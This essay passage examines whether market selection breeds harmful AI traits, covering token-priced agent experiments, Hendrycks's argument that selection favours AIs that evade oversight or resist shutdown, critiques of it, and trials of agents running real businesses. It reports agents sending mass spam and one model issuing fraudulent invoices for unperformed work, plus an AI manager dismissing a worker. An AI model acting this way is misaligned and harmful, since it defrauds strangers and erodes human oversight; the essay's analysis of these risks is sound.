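The populations diverged because of how each market paid its agents. In the first market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round. In the second, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer but skipped the working they needed to get the sum right. Late in the experiment, prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second included "You are a silent calculator".

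No agent knew the payment rules, remembered earlier rounds or was told how it was doing. The survivors happened to behave in ways the rules rewarded, like Alchian's travellers who happened to leave Chicago on the right road. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the agents left at the end descended from the same one of the original 20.

Accuracy rose in the random population too. Rewriting the prompts may have tended to produce more careful instructions, although the rise could be due to chance. Selection therefore probably accounts for only part of the improvement in the first market. In the second, selection lowered accuracy despite any tendency of rewriting to raise it.

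These results weaken the objection that companies using the same model will be too alike for selection to work. But a few words of instruction made an unusually large difference, because the model often got the sums wrong unless it wrote out the steps. The researchers also built in the speed by immediately replacing each bankrupt agent with a near copy of a winner, which doesn't happen when a real insurer fails.

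The second market also had no customers who cared about the answers. A payroll bureau that got 90% of its payslips wrong would soon lose its clients. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the danger is greater where buyers can't easily check the work. A company that chooses agents by their cost could lower the quality of its work without noticing.

### Traits that nobody chose

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes the same kind of process with a much worse outcome. He expects companies to hand over decisions step by step. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. They then give the agent vaguer goals and access to bank accounts, and eventually let it hire and fire. He expects that companies that refuse will lose to those that accept.

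The home insurer would face this temptation. If its staff stopped re-examining claims the agent has already paid, they would have about 10% less work, and the insurer might not notice the harm for a long time.

Hendrycks then applies selection to the agents themselves. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes earn more. Agents that merely appear useful, or that are hard to switch off, will also tend to spread. He calls these traits "selfish", meaning that they help an agent spread at people's expense, whether or not the agent has any intentions.

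His first step holds only if cautious companies lose business quickly, and they usually don't. Sales respond so weakly to productivity that a careful insurer could probably keep its checks for years. Imitation may be the greater danger, because managers who see a rival drop its checks may do the same long before they lose any customers.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object to the second step. They argue that blind selection in the wild favours selfishness, but breeders can select for the traits they want. Many dogs are gentle because people did not breed from the aggressive ones. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich also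 note that companies borrow ideas from competitors, which weakens selection between separate lines of descent.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to control than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its developers understand it poorly. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe either, since an army could breed it to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed unsupervised would be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry borrows a similar distinction from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. He counts much of today's AI development as breeding, because people set the benchmarks and decide which versions to keep.

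The arithmetic market was a breeder scenario, and it still produced something nobody would want. The researchers controlled all the copying, but they priced tokens and not accuracy. This supports a modest version of Hendrycks's argument, in which selecting for one trait brings others along, but it is not evidence that agents will come to seek power.

### How far agents are from running a company

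In the latest test, every business that AI agents ran alone lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* began on 30 November 2026 with 15 real online businesses, five run by each of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and email. The agents chose what to sell, and nobody was allowed to help them.

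| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports total revenue of $698, so the businesses spent roughly $3,400 to earn it. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan, and Andon Labs attributed that conclusion to pessimism more than data. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test shows more about how agents start a business than about how they would run an established one.

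An earlier test went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had sent 2,797 spam emails. When email providers blocked one model, Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. This happened without selection, so an open-ended goal can be enough to produce the behaviour that Hendrycks fears.

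AI agents do better in simulations than with real customers, who are less predictable. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025, staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. The shop was profitable in its second phase, but The Decoder reports mixed results from adding an AI "CEO", which cut discounts by about 80%.

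Within a year of the first vending machine, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. At its San Francisco shop, the AI manager, Luna, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, explains that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that the episode showed how rarely agents act without a prompt. In September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

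Agents also fall short as ordinary employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

All of this could change quickly. If the time horizon that METR measures keeps doubling at its recent pace, it would grow from 27 hours to a year of full-time work (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years, around the autumn of 2028. But METR's tasks have checkable answers, and a shop manager may need a year of sales to find out whether a decision was right.
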